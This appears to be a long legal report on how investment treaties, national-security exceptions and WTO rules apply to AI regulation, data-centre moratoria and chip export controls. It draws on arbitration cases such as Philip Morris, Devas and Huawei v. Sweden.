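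Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. It is unclear whether copyright protects numbers that a machine calculates, so a company would more likely claim its weights as a trade secret. To qualify, the weights must be secret and commercially valuable, and the company must take reasonable precautions against disclosure. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download no longer meets the secrecy requirement. Some recent treaties help investors by listing "undisclosed information" or "technology" among protected assets.

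The weights might also fail the duration test if a tribunal considered them alone. The *Salini* tribunal mentioned a minimum of two to five years, and many AI models are out of date sooner. But tribunals usually examine the whole business operation, so a company would describe its investment as the local subsidiary, the servers, the customer contracts and the weights together.

A state may also object that the investment was illegal from the start, for example because the company trained its model on data taken in breach of local privacy law or skipped a required security review. According to Eftekhar, the tribunal must ask whether the company broke the law, whether it did so when setting up the investment, and whether the law was so fundamental that breaking it deprives the investment of protection. A breach years later would not normally defeat jurisdiction.

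### An investment in the host state's territory

Treaties normally protect only investments in the territory of the state the investor is suing. In *Bayview v. Mexico* (2007), Texas irrigation districts accused Mexico of holding back water that should have reached them through the Rio Grande. Their farms and irrigation works were all in Texas. The tribunal held that the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) did not protect investments wholly confined to the investor's own country, even if a neighbour's decisions harmed them.

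*Apotex v. United States* (2013) concerned a Canadian company that made generic drugs in Canada and sought permission to sell them in the United States. The tribunal regarded the company's spending to meet American requirements as preparation for exports, not as an investment in the United States.

The Swiss inspection company SGS had more success in *SGS v. Philippines* (2004). It did most of its work abroad, checking goods before they were shipped to the Philippines. But its liaison office there employed several people and coordinated much of the operation, and the tribunal accepted that as a sufficient connection. In *LESI v. Algeria* (2006), a case about a contract to build a dam, the tribunal held that money spent in the investor's home country can count if it goes towards the project abroad.

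A company that serves a country's chatbot users from servers elsewhere looks most like Apotex. Lightfoot and colleagues suggest that local users or revenue might be enough in some cases, but Eftekhar's doubts fit the decisions better. SGS worked for the Philippine government under a contract, while an ordinary chatbot company has no contract with the state and may have no staff there.

*LESI* would not help much with model weights either, because a developer usually trains a general model for customers everywhere. It could help if the developer spent money at home adapting a model for one foreign country's hospitals under a contract with that country's health ministry.

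A state's own laws can create the territorial link that a foreign AI developer needs to bring an investment claim. Several countries require companies to store certain data locally, and a company that builds a data centre to comply has made an investment there. A state that requires a developer to build local servers and then blocks its chatbot therefore faces a greater risk of a claim than a state that blocks a chatbot run entirely from abroad.

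### What states promise investors

Almost 95% of investment treaties require fair and equitable treatment, according to Lightfoot and colleagues. This standard protects investors against arbitrary decisions, unfair procedures and, in many cases, the frustration of their legitimate expectations. Those expectations are strongest when officials made a specific promise and the investor relied on it. Tribunals disagree more about whether investors can expect the general law to stay the same. Some treaties, including the US-Korea agreement, limit the protection to the minimum standard in customary international law, which is harder to breach.

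National treatment means treating foreign investors no worse than domestic ones in like circumstances. In *S.D. Myers v. Canada* (2000), a tribunal found that Canada had breached this duty by banning exports of hazardous waste to protect Canadian waste companies. An AI company making such a claim would first have to identify a comparable domestic company. A state could reasonably argue that a start-up with a small model is not in like circumstances to a foreign company with one of the world's most powerful models.

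Direct expropriation happens when a state takes property or transfers its ownership. In indirect expropriation, the owner keeps legal title, but the state's measures substantially deprive the owner of the investment's value or of control over the investment. A fall in profits is not normally enough to count as indirect expropriation.

Most older bilateral treaties do not ban forced technology transfer. Newer trade agreements, such as the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada, forbid states from requiring investors to hand over technology or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business there.

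### A licence that requires access to weights

A state might license powerful AI models only if its safety regulator can examine their weights. Lightfoot and colleagues suggest that such a condition might be a forced transfer even if the state calls it a cybersecurity or transparency rule. The strength of a developer's claim depends largely on what the regulator can do with the weights. If the regulator's staff test the model on the developer's own computers and cannot take a copy, the developer has not transferred much. The developer has a strong claim if it must give a copy to a state laboratory that is building a rival model.

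The outcome of a case could depend on the treaty's exact wording. For instance, the draft EU-China investment agreement bans forced transfers to "a natural person or an enterprise", and a state could argue that its regulator is neither.

A regulator's access to model weights would probably not be expropriation by itself, because the developer could still use and sell the model. If the weights leaked through the regulator's carelessness, they might lose their value as a trade secret, and the claim would become much stronger. The state could reduce this risk by allowing access only in secure rooms, recording every inspection and prohibiting copies.

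Requiring access to the developer's weights would risk breaching fair and equitable treatment mainly if officials had promised that it could keep them private. The requirement would raise a national treatment issue if a comparable domestic developer got a licence without allowing access to its weights.

### A sudden ban on a model

Suppose a state bans a foreign model overnight after criminals used it in a cyberattack. The developer has a local office and servers, so the treaty covers its business. Its best argument would probably be about procedure. The state would have a weak case if it gave no reasons, refused to hear the developer and offered no way to have the ban lifted. A tribunal would be more forgiving of a temporary suspension in an emergency, especially if the state held a hearing soon afterwards.

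Whether a ban counts as expropriation depends partly on how long it lasts and how much it affects the whole business. Lightfoot and colleagues think that a week-long block, like Sri Lanka's on several social networks in 2019, may be too short. Even a permanent ban might not qualify if the developer could still sell its other models. For example, a developer that earned 30% of its local revenue from the banned model would keep most of its income.

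The developer could also argue discrimination if an equally capable domestic model had helped in similar attacks and stayed on the market. The rule against forced transfers would apply only if officials offered to lift the ban in exchange for the model's weights or other technology.

Many governments would justify such a ban on national security grounds. That defence is at issue in both Huawei's exclusion from Sweden's 5G network and the Dutch intervention in the chip maker Nexperia.

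### A moratorium on data centres

Tom's Hardware's *Thailand asks data center operators to suspend 49 buildouts* reports that Thailand wants operators to stop work until it has a complete legal framework. In Spain, three large investors threatened in September to withdraw €9 billion if a planned decree on data centres went ahead, and the industry warned of litigation, according to Economía Digital's *El sector de centros de datos avisa de guerra judicial* (2026). By late November, Oren's *Spain Introduces Strict Environmental Rules for Data Centres* (2026) had reported new rules, apparently the same decree.

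A company affected by a moratorium would want to cite *Metalclad v. Mexico* (2000). Mexican federal officials had led Metalclad, an American company, to believe it had all the permits it needed for a hazardous-waste landfill. After the company built the landfill, the municipality refused a construction permit. The tribunal found unfair treatment and indirect expropriation, and awarded about $16.7 million. It based the sum on what Metalclad had invested rather than on future profits, because the landfill had never operated.

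Suppose a company has spent $300 million on a data centre, expected to earn $1 billion in profit from it, and can resell the land and equipment for $120 million. Under that approach, its claim would be worth $180 million plus interest, with nothing for the lost profit.

A moratorium is easier to defend if it applies to everyone, has an end date and does not cancel permits already granted. WilmerHale warns that tribunals have found expropriation where a state withdrew a project's rights because of local opposition, even though less intrusive measures were available. The firm also cites Chile, where a data centre partly lost its permits and underwent a major redesign because of environmental concerns.

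National treatment would matter if the moratorium stopped foreign projects while local ones continued. Developers are already making a similar complaint under the US Constitution. Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* reports federal lawsuits accusing cities and counties of targeting particular projects. A foreign developer with a suitable treaty could bring the complaint against the United States itself, because a state is internationally responsible for its local governments' actions. A ban on forced technology transfer would matter only if a developer had to share its technology to get an exemption.

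### The record of technology cases

The study by Lightfoot and colleagues lists 14 disputes between technology companies or their investors and states. Most concern government contracts and concessions, and few concern new regulation. The table groups them by subject and gives their status in February 2026.

| Subject | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Government contracts and concessions, such as border systems and internet domains | 8 | One win for the state, two settlements, one discontinued, four pending |
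| Exclusions and frozen deals on security grounds | 2 | Both pending |
| Action by regulators or prosecutors against a business | 3 | Two pending, one never filed |
| Disclosure of data | 1 | Pending |

Nine of the 14 cases were pending, and the other five had produced very little money for investors. IBM settled with Ecuador for $3.5 million over unpaid fees. A Guatemalan telecoms company settled with El Salvador and received no payment. Colombia defeated an American company that had lost its contract to run the ".co" internet domain. None of the five cases ended in an award of damages against a state, though Lightfoot and colleagues call the results mixed.

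Uber formally notified Colombia of an investment dispute in December 2019, after it was ordered to stop its ride-hailing service there. A Colombian court revoked the order a few months later, and Uber did not file a claim. Uber was also challenging the order under Colombian law, so the timing does not show that the threat of a claim influenced the judges.

The list omits some threatened claims. For example, White & Case reports that investors in the online retailer Coupang have given South Korea notice of a claim over its response to a data breach. The investors say the authorities treated Coupang more harshly than comparable Korean and Chinese companies.

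No investor is publicly known to have filed a treaty claim against AI regulation itself, but one could exist because some arbitrations are confidential. Claims are likely to be few so far because many AI laws are new, their main obligations may not yet apply, and companies that want a government's business have reason not to sue it.

### Do investor claims deter safety rules?

Critics of investor-state arbitration worry that it discourages governments from passing laws. Perrone, Sullivan and Changoe (2026), in *ISDS vs. the Climate*, a report for environmental campaigners, describe "regulatory chill" as a state's decision to withdraw, weaken or not enforce a legitimate rule because an investor has threatened a claim. They argue that investors often get what they want without filing a case.

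The argument can hold even if investors rarely win. If a company claims $1 billion and has a one-in-ten chance of success, the expected cost to the state is $100 million before legal fees. A small country may prefer to wait and see what happens to other countries that regulate first. Officials who apply existing rules may also hesitate. EJIL: Talk!'s *Investment Arbitration as Ransom?* (2026) uses the term "administrative chill" in discussing the claim against Luxembourg by Mikhail Fridman, a businessman on the EU's sanctions list. An AI regulator that grants or refuses licences case by case could face similar pressure.

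#### The Philip Morris cases

The best-known examples come from tobacco. In 2010 Philip Morris brought an ICSID claim against Uruguay over two rules. One limited each cigarette brand to a single version, which led the company to withdraw seven of its 12 products. The other required health warnings to cover 80% of the front and back of each pack. The company claimed about $22 million.

The tribunal rejected Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay in 2016. It held that both rules were a valid use of the state's power to protect public health, and that the company's business had kept enough of its value to rule out expropriation. On fair treatment, it found that Uruguay had never promised to leave its tobacco rules unchanged. It also gave the government considerable room to judge what public health required. One arbitrator dissented in part because he considered the rule on brand versions arbitrary.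 Philip Morris had to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs of about $10 million.

Philip Morris challenged Australia's 2011 law on plain cigarette packaging under Australia's investment treaty with Hong Kong. The government had announced the policy in April 2010, and Philip Morris moved ownership of its Australian business to a Hong Kong company in February 2011. In 2015 the tribunal dismissed the case as an abuse of rights, because Philip Morris had restructured when it could already foresee the dispute. The tribunal did not decide whether plain packaging breached the treaty. Australia recovered only about half of its costs.

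Both states kept their laws, but New Zealand seems to have been more cautious. It announced in 2013 that it would introduce plain packaging but would wait until the challenges to Australia's law were resolved. Its parliament passed the law in 2016. We cannot attribute the whole delay to investor arbitration, because other governments were also challenging Australia at the World Trade Organization.

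#### What the studies find

Regulatory chill is hard to measure, since a minister who drops an idea early may leave no record of the reason. In a 2014 doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, Christine Côté looked for it in health, safety and environmental regulation and found no observable evidence. For a 2016 study, Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott interviewed current and former officials in Ontario and found that ministries had changed how they vetted proposals to account for trade and investment risks.

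Carolina Moehlecke studied the tobacco disputes in 2020 and found that other governments were slower to adopt the challenged policies while the outcome was uncertain, but the effect was limited. This fits New Zealand's behaviour. Côté's result is compatible with hers, because a broad measure of regulation could miss a delay to one policy in a few countries.

None of these studies concerns AI, but they suggest that the first claim against an AI safety law could lead other governments to wait for the result before copying the law, even if the claim failed. The tobacco cases took four to six years, and several generations of AI models could appear in that time.

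### How much freedom tribunals leave

Defenders of the system reply that states seldom lose over proportionate rules that treat everyone alike. Besides *Philip Morris v. Uruguay*, they can point to *Methanex v. United States* (2005), in which a Canadian company challenged California's ban on a petrol additive that had polluted drinking water. The tribunal held that a non-discriminatory rule, adopted for a public purpose through a fair procedure, is not expropriation unless the government had given the investor specific commitments. In *Chemtura v. Canada* (2010), another tribunal upheld restrictions on a pesticide.

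Recent figures also suggest that investors who file claims often get no money. According to the law firm DWF, the share of ICSID claims dismissed rose from 24% to 40% in the 2026 financial year, and the share of awards with no damages rose from 51% to 70%. These figures cover all kinds of dispute, many of them over contracts or seized property. They also exclude successful threats to file a claim, so they counter only part of the critics' argument.

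The condition about specific commitments is important for AI because governments are competing for data centres with tax breaks, cheap power and quick permits. The renewable-energy awards against Spain came after it withdrew similar incentives. A state may therefore face more legal risk from breaking a promise to a data-centre investor than from requiring every developer to test its models.

An AI safety law may also be harder to justify than a tobacco law. Uruguay could rely on decades of medical research and a World Health Organization treaty, and the tribunal did not expect it to carry out its own studies. Evidence about the most serious AI risks is newer and more disputed. States could strengthen their position by agreeing on an international testing standard and basing their national laws on it. They should also record why they chose a rule and which alternatives they considered.

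### Writing the right to regulate into treaties

The most direct remedy is a carve-out, a clause that excludes a subject from investor arbitration. Under the CPTPP, a 2018 trade agreement between Pacific countries, a state may refuse to arbitrate investors' claims against tobacco controls. States could write a similar clause for AI safety.

States that want to carve AI regulation out of an investment treaty would have to decide what the clause covers. A carve-out for all rules about AI might include data-centre permits, copyright and online content, and a government could use it to protect measures that discriminate against foreign companies. A narrower clause could cover only non-discriminatory measures to prevent serious harm from AI systems. But somebody would have to decide whether a particular measure qualified, and the company could at least start a case to argue that it didn't.

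A right-to-regulate clause keeps arbitration available but sets rules for how arbitrators interpret the treaty's protections. In their 2016 treaty, the EU and Canada agreed that a change in the law is not a breach merely because it reduces an investor's expected profits. They also agreed that non-discriminatory measures to protect public welfare are not indirect expropriation, except in rare cases where their effect is manifestly excessive. These provisions would help a state defend a testing requirement, but they would help much less if officials had refused a licence without giving a reason.

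A treaty exception may not spare a state from compensating investors unless it says so. In *Eco Oro v. Colombia* (2021), a Canadian company had lost mining rights in a protected mountain wetland. The treaty allowed measures necessary to protect the environment, but a majority of the tribunal held that this did not excuse Colombia from compensating the company. Canada had argued the opposite. In 2024, after years of further argument, the tribunal awarded no damages. An AI exception should therefore state that a measure it covers is not a breach and creates no duty to pay compensation.

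New treaty wording does not change the roughly 2,500 existing treaties, many of which continue to protect existing investments for ten years or more after a state withdraws. An investor might also try to use a most-favoured-nation clause to claim a broader protection from one of the state's older treaties. Renegotiation is slow. India overhauled its investment treaties between 2015 and 2017, and its 2026 treaty with Israel is its first since then with a member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to WilmerHale's *The India-Israel BIT* (2026).

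Two states can act faster by issuing a joint interpretation of their existing investment treaty, as the NAFTA countries did in 2001 to narrow fair and equitable treatment. A treaty on AI safety could change the rules for many states at once if its members agreed that investors may not claim compensation, under the members' investment treaties with each other, for measures the AI treaty requires. Investors from countries outside the AI treaty could still sue, so the protection would depend on how many of the main AI companies' home states joined.

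## National security, export controls and disputes over chips

A government that shuts out a foreign chip maker or AI company will often argue that national security required it. Many treaties contain a security exception, which lets a state depart from its obligations in order to protect its essential security. Governments now treat most advanced computing as a security matter, so the treaties would give technology companies very little protection if arbitrators had to accept every such argument. But if arbitrators could decide the question afresh, three private lawyers could overrule a defence ministry on risks they know much less about.

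### How much a tribunal may review

How far arbitrators can review a state's security measures depends mostly on a few words in the treaty. A self-judging exception covers whatever the state "considers necessary" for its essential security. Other exceptions cover measures that are "necessary" for that purpose or "directed to" it, and the arbitrators decide whether a measure qualifies. The International Court of Justice drew this distinction in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). It reviewed an American trade embargo because the exception in the treaty between the two countries covered "necessary" measures and lacked the words "it considers".

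| Wording | Example | What arbitrators can review |
|---|---|---|
| "It considers necessary", and the tribunal must find that the exception applies | US-Korea trade agreement | Almost nothing once the state invokes the clause |
| "It considers necessary" | CPTPP | Probably good faith and a plausible link to security |
| "Necessary" | Germany-India investment treaty | Whether security required the measure, with some deference |
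| "Directed to" | Mauritius-India investment treaty | Whether the measure was aimed at essential security |
| No exception | China-Sweden investment treaty | Whether the state broke the treaty, and any defence of necessity |

The second row is uncertain. Du (2022), in *Huawei Strikes Back*, explains that states must carry out all their treaty promises in good faith, so a tribunal could still reject an obvious pretext. Critics reply that the clauses contain no such test and that "good faith" is too vague to apply to security decisions.

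Necessity is a separate defence in customary international law, and a state can use it even if the treaty has no security exception. The state must show that its measure was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The measure must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other states concerned, and the state must not have contributed to the emergency. When a security exception applies, the state has normally not broken the treaty, whereas necessity only excuses a breach and the state may still owe compensation.

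In early cases about Argentina's financial crisis, tribunals agreed that an economic collapse could threaten essential security, but some read the word "necessary" in the treaty's security exception as if it meant the much stricter customary rule of necessity. Later tribunals have treated the two as separate. A state that bans a foreign AI model to prevent possible future cyberattacks would struggle to prove, under the customary rule, that the peril was imminent or that a ban was its only option. It would have a much better chance under a treaty exception.

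### One cancelled contract, two results

In 2005 the commercial arm of India's space agency, Antrix, agreed to lease satellite capacity to Devas, an Indian company that planned to sell high-speed internet. The Indian cabinet's security committee cancelled the deal in February 2011, saying that the armed forces, paramilitary forces, railways and other public services needed radio spectrum. Devas's shareholders in Mauritius brought an arbitration under one treaty, and Deutsche Telekom, which had bought about a fifth of the company, brought another under a different treaty.

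The Mauritius treaty protected action "directed to" essential security. In *Devas v. India*, the arbitrators held in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's 2016 *Award on Jurisdiction and Merits* that this wording did not require the action to be necessary. They also held that an investor challenging a security decision faces "a heavy burden of proof" and would have to show something like bad faith or a measure unrelated to essential security.

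But they accepted only India's military and paramilitary needs as security reasons, and rejected train tracking, disaster warnings and distance learning. The tribunal attributed 60% of the termination to essential security, according to White & Case. For the rest, it found expropriation and unfair treatment, according to *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach*, from the research institute IISD. India's space department announced that its liability was limited to 40% of the investment's value (Millennium Post's *Devas-Antrix deal*). The tribunal later awarded about $111 million plus interest. If that was 40% of the loss, the security exception reduced India's liability by about $167 million.

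The treaty Deutsche Telekom invoked allowed restrictions only "to the extent necessary" for essential security. The tribunal asked whether the cancellation was principally aimed at protecting security and whether India had reasonable alternatives that would have complied better with its treaty obligations. It did not require an emergency or proof that India had no other option, as IISD explains. India failed on both points in 2017 and later had to pay $93 million plus interest.

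India's own files hurt its case. At a 2009 meeting, officials had discussed looking for other ways to meet the military's needs. A secret note to the prime minister attributed the cancellation to a lack of transparency and to contract terms that favoured Devas. Years after the cancellation, the government still had not settled how to use the spectrum. Litigation was still under way more than 14 years after the cabinet's decision, with a US appeals court judgment from October 2025 listed in the case database italaw's *Deutsche Telekom AG v. Republic of India* (2025).

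The different wording is one reason the two tribunals reached different results, but probably not the only one. The *Devas* majority largely accepted the official reason for the military share, while the *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal checked that reason against what officials had written at the time. A future tribunal could follow either approach.

Suppose a state takes over a foreign-owned data centre worth $500 million and gives 60% of the capacity to its army and 40% to its weather service. Under the approach in *Devas*, it might owe $200 million, for the weather service's share. Under a clause that covers only "necessary" security measures, it might owe the full $500 million if the army could have rented the same capacity elsewhere.

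In *Global Telecom v. Canada* (2020), the tribunal deferred heavily to the state on national security. An Egyptian investor wanted to convert its non-voting shares in a Canadian mobile company into voting shares, and claimed that Canada's security review was arbitrary and opaque. The claim failed. According to Du, the tribunal considered only how officials had conducted the review, not whether Canada's security concerns were genuine or rational. A foreign AI company may therefore have a better chance arguing that it was denied a hearing than arguing that its product is safe.

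### Huawei v. Sweden

Since January 2020, Sweden's telecoms regulator, PTS, has had to consult the security police and the armed forces before it licenses a mobile network. On 20 October 2020, PTS admitted four operators to its auction of 5G frequencies. The operators could not install new products from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE in the central functions of the network, and they had to remove any existing Huawei and ZTE products from those functions by 1 January 2025. The licences run until the end of 2045.

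Huawei's *Request for Arbitration* (2022) concentrates on how this happened. PTS itself had advised the government in 2019 against attaching security conditions to individual licences. In May 2020 it told operators that no supplier was excluded, and one operator says the security authorities told it the same on 3 September. Less than four weeks later, those authorities recommended excluding Huawei. The operators had four days to comment on the recommendation, and Huawei says it had no chance to comment. The chief executive of Ericsson, Huawei's Swedish rival, also criticised the decision. This is Huawei's account, and Sweden disputes the claim.

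Huawei first challenged Sweden's ban on its 5G equipment in the Swedish courts, where an appeals court upheld the ban (TelecomLead's *Court in Sweden upholds ban on Huawei sale of 5G network*). Before that ruling, in January 2022, Huawei had also filed a claim at ICSID, alleging discrimination, unfair treatment and indirect expropriation. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, lists the claim at 5.2 billion Swedish kronor, or about $569 million, in its case list *Sweden*.

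Du traces that figure to Huawei's estimate of the revenue it would lose between 2021 and 2025. A tribunal would normally compensate Huawei for lost profit, which is much smaller than lost revenue. At a profit margin of 10%, for example, the loss would be 520 million kronor, although Huawei could also claim for later years.

The China-Sweden treaty has no security exception, so Sweden has to show that it did not break the treaty or prove necessity. Du still expects Huawei to have difficulty winning. Arbitrators will probably accept that the security of 5G networks is a national security matter, and may ask only whether some respectable experts support Sweden's reasons. Sweden could point to Britain, where inspectors examined Huawei's products for years and repeatedly found serious problems in its software engineering, though never a deliberate back door.

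Other countries responded to similar risks in different ways. *Politicization of the 5G Rollout* (Bogdanova, 2023) contrasts Australia's complete ban with Switzerland's policy of letting operators choose their suppliers. Britain at first excluded Huawei only from the core of the network, then decided in 2020 to remove it from 5G entirely by 2027. Huawei can argue from these examples that Sweden had milder options. Sweden can reply that several governments considered the same company and reasonably concluded that a ban was safer.

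Du is probably right about the reasons for the ban, but less clearly right about the procedure. Secrecy may explain why Sweden withheld intelligence, but not why it could not give Huawei a summary of its concerns and a few weeks to answer them.

The arbitration has moved slowly. In April 2023 the tribunal refused to hear Sweden's objections in a separate phase (Transnational Dispute Management's *Huawei Technologies Co., Ltd. v Kingdom of Sweden* (2023)) because they overlapped with the main dispute (Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden’s Request To Bifurcate Huawei’s 5G Ban Claim* (2023)). According to a decision published by ICSID, the European Commission also asked to file a submission, and Sweden supported the request while Huawei opposed it.

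The hearing took place in London from 25 November to 5 December 2024. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) then allowed each side up to 135,000 more words of argument and set the last filing, on costs, for June 2025. UNCTAD still listed the case as pending in August 2026, 19 months after the deadline for removing the equipment.

### Nexperia, Hikvision and Coupang

White & Case describes three newer disputes in which investors have threatened a claim or given formal notice of one.

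In September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law, the Goods Availability Act, to intervene in Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The government alleged that Nexperia was improperly transferring production assets, money and intellectual property out of Europe. A Dutch court removed the chief executive and placed most of the shares in trust. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which threatened car production in several countries. The Dutch government suspended its order that November, and in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation of the company.

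Wingtech has given notice of a dispute under the China-Netherlands investment treaty. The suspension of the ministry's order makes it harder to argue that the order destroyed the investment. But Wingtech can also complain about the court's measures, because a state is responsible under international law for what its courts do.

In June 2025, Canada ordered Hikvision to close its Canadian business, citing the risk that Chinese law could oblige the company to help with espionage. Hikvision has challenged the order in Canada's Federal Court and threatened a treaty claim. The security exception in the Canada-China treaty is self-judging but narrow. As Du explains, it covers only matters such as arms traffic, nuclear weapons and war or another emergency in international relations, and a ban on surveillance cameras does not obviously qualify.

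Consent may be a bigger obstacle for Hikvision. The treaty excludes certain decisions under the Investment Canada Act from arbitration, and Canada used that act to close the business. Hikvision could argue that the exclusion covers decisions about admitting an investment, not an order to shut one that had operated for years. A tribunal would have to settle this before it reached the security question.

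Coupang's American investors rely on the US-Korea agreement. If Korea invoked the agreement's security exception, the tribunal would have to find that it applied. But Korea would harm its diplomatic relations by calling its response to a data breach a matter of essential security, especially against investors from its main military ally.

### Paying for a security order

A Danish case shows that a court can order compensation without questioning the security decision. In 2023 Denmark's cybersecurity agency ordered the network operator TDC NET to remove Huawei equipment from part of its fibre network. Xu (2026), in *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m*, reports that in June 2026 the Eastern High Court awarded TDC NET 80 million of the 195 million Danish kroner it sought.

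The court treated the order as expropriation under the Danish constitution, which guarantees full compensation. TDC NET had built the network in good faith since 2011, and the order in practice forced it to replace the whole system. The order also targeted TDC NET specifically and went further than ordinary regulation.

The judgment is of limited help to Huawei against Sweden, because TDC NET, a Danish company, owned the equipment, while Huawei mainly lost future sales. An investment tribunal might also find no expropriation, as in *Philip Morris v. Uruguay*. The Danish approach might still suit AI hardware, because a government that orders a cloud company to scrap foreign chips could keep its intelligence secret and argue only about the cost of replacing the chips.

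### Chips at the World Trade Organization

States can challenge each other's export controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO), but companies cannot. In the compute contract case, neither the developer nor the supplier could bring a complaint about the refused licence, but the government of the country waiting for the chips could if both it and the exporting country were WTO members. Even if that government won, the companies would receive no compensation. The WTO would normally recommend that the losing state change its rules and, if it did not, allow the winning state to impose trade sanctions.

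The main WTO agreement on goods, the GATT, generally forbids members to restrict exports through quotas or licences. Article XXI makes an exception for certain actions that a member "considers necessary" to protect its essential security. These include actions on trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, and actions "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

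*Investment Arbitrators Weigh In on GATT Article XXI* (2018) notes that the *Devas* tribunal cited Article XXI in 2016 as an example of a self-judging clause. In 2019 a WTO panel, a group of experts appointed to hear one dispute, ruled on Ukraine's challenge to Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia to Central Asia. The panel held that it could review part of the clause. It could decide for itself whether an emergency existed, and it found that one did after the events of 2014. States could largely define their own security interests, but their measures had to be at least plausible as a way to protect those interests. Russia's measures met that test, so Ukraine lost.

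The United States had told the panel that WTO members alone decide when Article XXI applies. It lost on that point again in December 2022, when panels ruled on complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye about its tariffs on steel and aluminium. It argued that excess production abroad threatened industries important to its defence. The panels held that the excess production was not an emergency in international relations, which had to be comparable in gravity to war. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed.

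#### China's complaint about chip controls

The United States sharply restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022. China filed a WTO complaint (DS615) that December, arguing, among other things, that the controls were export restrictions that the GATT prohibits. The United States agreed to consultations but maintained that the WTO could not review national security measures. The dispute has not gone to a panel.

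The panels' approach would make it difficult for the United States to use an emergency as a defence. Its relations with China were tense in 2022, but the two countries still had diplomatic ties and traded on an enormous scale. The clause on military supplies offers a better defence, since the same chips can train a commercial chatbot and help to design weapons. China would reply that most of the affected buyers are civilian companies, and the panel would have to decide how indirect a military connection the clause allows.

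In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. China could also argue that a government willing to license a chip for a share of the revenue does not really consider the ban necessary for its security. The United States could answer that it still screens the customers and withholds its best chips, which might well be enough under the lenient plausibility test.

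#### An appeal that nobody can hear

Even if China won, the ruling might never become binding. A panel report becomes binding when the WTO's members adopt it, which is almost automatic unless one side appeals. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, but the United States has blocked new appointments for years, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear a new case. A losing state can therefore appeal and leave the dispute unresolved indefinitely, as the United States did with the steel rulings.

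Some members have created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, in which arbitrators hear appeals. The EU and China used it in a technology dispute over Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from pursuing cases abroad over patents needed for technical standards. The panel rejected most of the EU's claims, but the arbitrators reversed its main findings in July 2025, according to GreyB's *EU v China* (2026).

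China, the EU and Japan participate in the arrangement, but the United States does not. So China could get a final ruling on Japanese or EU restrictions on chip-making machines, even if those restrictions resulted from American pressure, but not on the American controls. The EU could also get a final ruling on Chinese limits on exports of rare metals that chip makers need.

### Agreements between governments on AI chips

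Governments increasingly decide who gets AI chips through bilateral deals. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a partnership that included a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to align their security rules with American ones and to prevent chips from reaching unauthorised users. Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum of understanding on AI with the United States that November. The announcements describe investment, access to chips and security safeguards, but do not name a court or tribunal to resolve disputes.

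To decide whether a memorandum binds the states that signed it, a court would look at its wording and the circumstances, not just its title. In a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain, the International Court of Justice held in 1994 that signed minutes of a meeting were a binding agreement because they recorded commitments the two states had accepted. The Gulf announcements mostly describe plans and shared aims, which points to a political commitment rather than a legally binding one. A specific promise in an unpublished text could still be binding, but the state relying on it would need a forum that both sides had accepted.

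In some agreements, the parties specify whether the terms are binding. The Technology Prosperity Deal that the United States and Britain signed in September 2025 covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing, and the two governments specified that it creates no legally binding obligations. Within three months, the United States had suspended work under the deal because it was unhappy with wider trade talks. Because the deal was not binding, Britain could negotiate but could not bring a claim for breach before a tribunal.

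The binding rules for Gulf buyers are mostly in American export licences. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. US regulations let the department change, suspend or revoke a licence without notice, and US law excludes most of its export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review.

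A Gulf company that loses its licence would also struggle to bring an investor claim. The United States has no investment treaty with Saudi Arabia or the Emirates, and a data centre in Abu Dhabi is not an investment in American territory. The company could still have a contract claim against its supplier, but a refused or revoked licence may excuse the supplier.

The United States has little reason to change this arrangement, because it can stop deliveries whenever it suspects that chips have gone to China. Buyers bear most of the risk. A Gulf government that has spent $10 billion on buildings and power plants could lose much of their value if the chips stop arriving, and its only remedy would be to negotiate.

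The two sides could agree on a limited dispute process without letting arbitrators decide what American security requires. An independent inspector could check whether chips are missing from a data centre, while Washington would keep the power to refuse future exports. The agreement could also require 60 days' notice before a revocation, except in an emergency, and a partial refund of prepayments if the inspector finds no chips missing. Arbitrators could handle the refund much as the Danish court handled TDC NET's claim, without questioning the security decision.

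## Harm to people and states outside any contract

Foreign victims with no contract normally begin in a national court.

### Suing a foreign AI company

The victim can usually sue in the company's home country, and often in the country where the harm occurred. In 1976 the EU's Court of Justice let a Dutch market gardener sue a French mining company in either country for discharging salt into the Rhine. That rule covers defendants based in the EU, but if the defendant is American, each European court applies its own national rules.

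US courts can be stricter about when they will hear claims against foreign defendants. In *J. McIntyre v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear a worker's claim against the English maker of the machine that injured him, because the company had not aimed its business at that state. A company that sells AI agents to customers in a country could not easily raise this objection in that country's courts. A developer that only publishes model weights for others to build on would have a better chance of avoiding jurisdiction.

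Suing in the company's home country makes it easier to collect damages, but an American judge may decide that another country's courts are more suitable. After gas from a chemical plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, India sued the plant's American parent company, Union Carbide, in New York. In 1986 the judge sent the case to India, where the company settled for $470 million in 1989.

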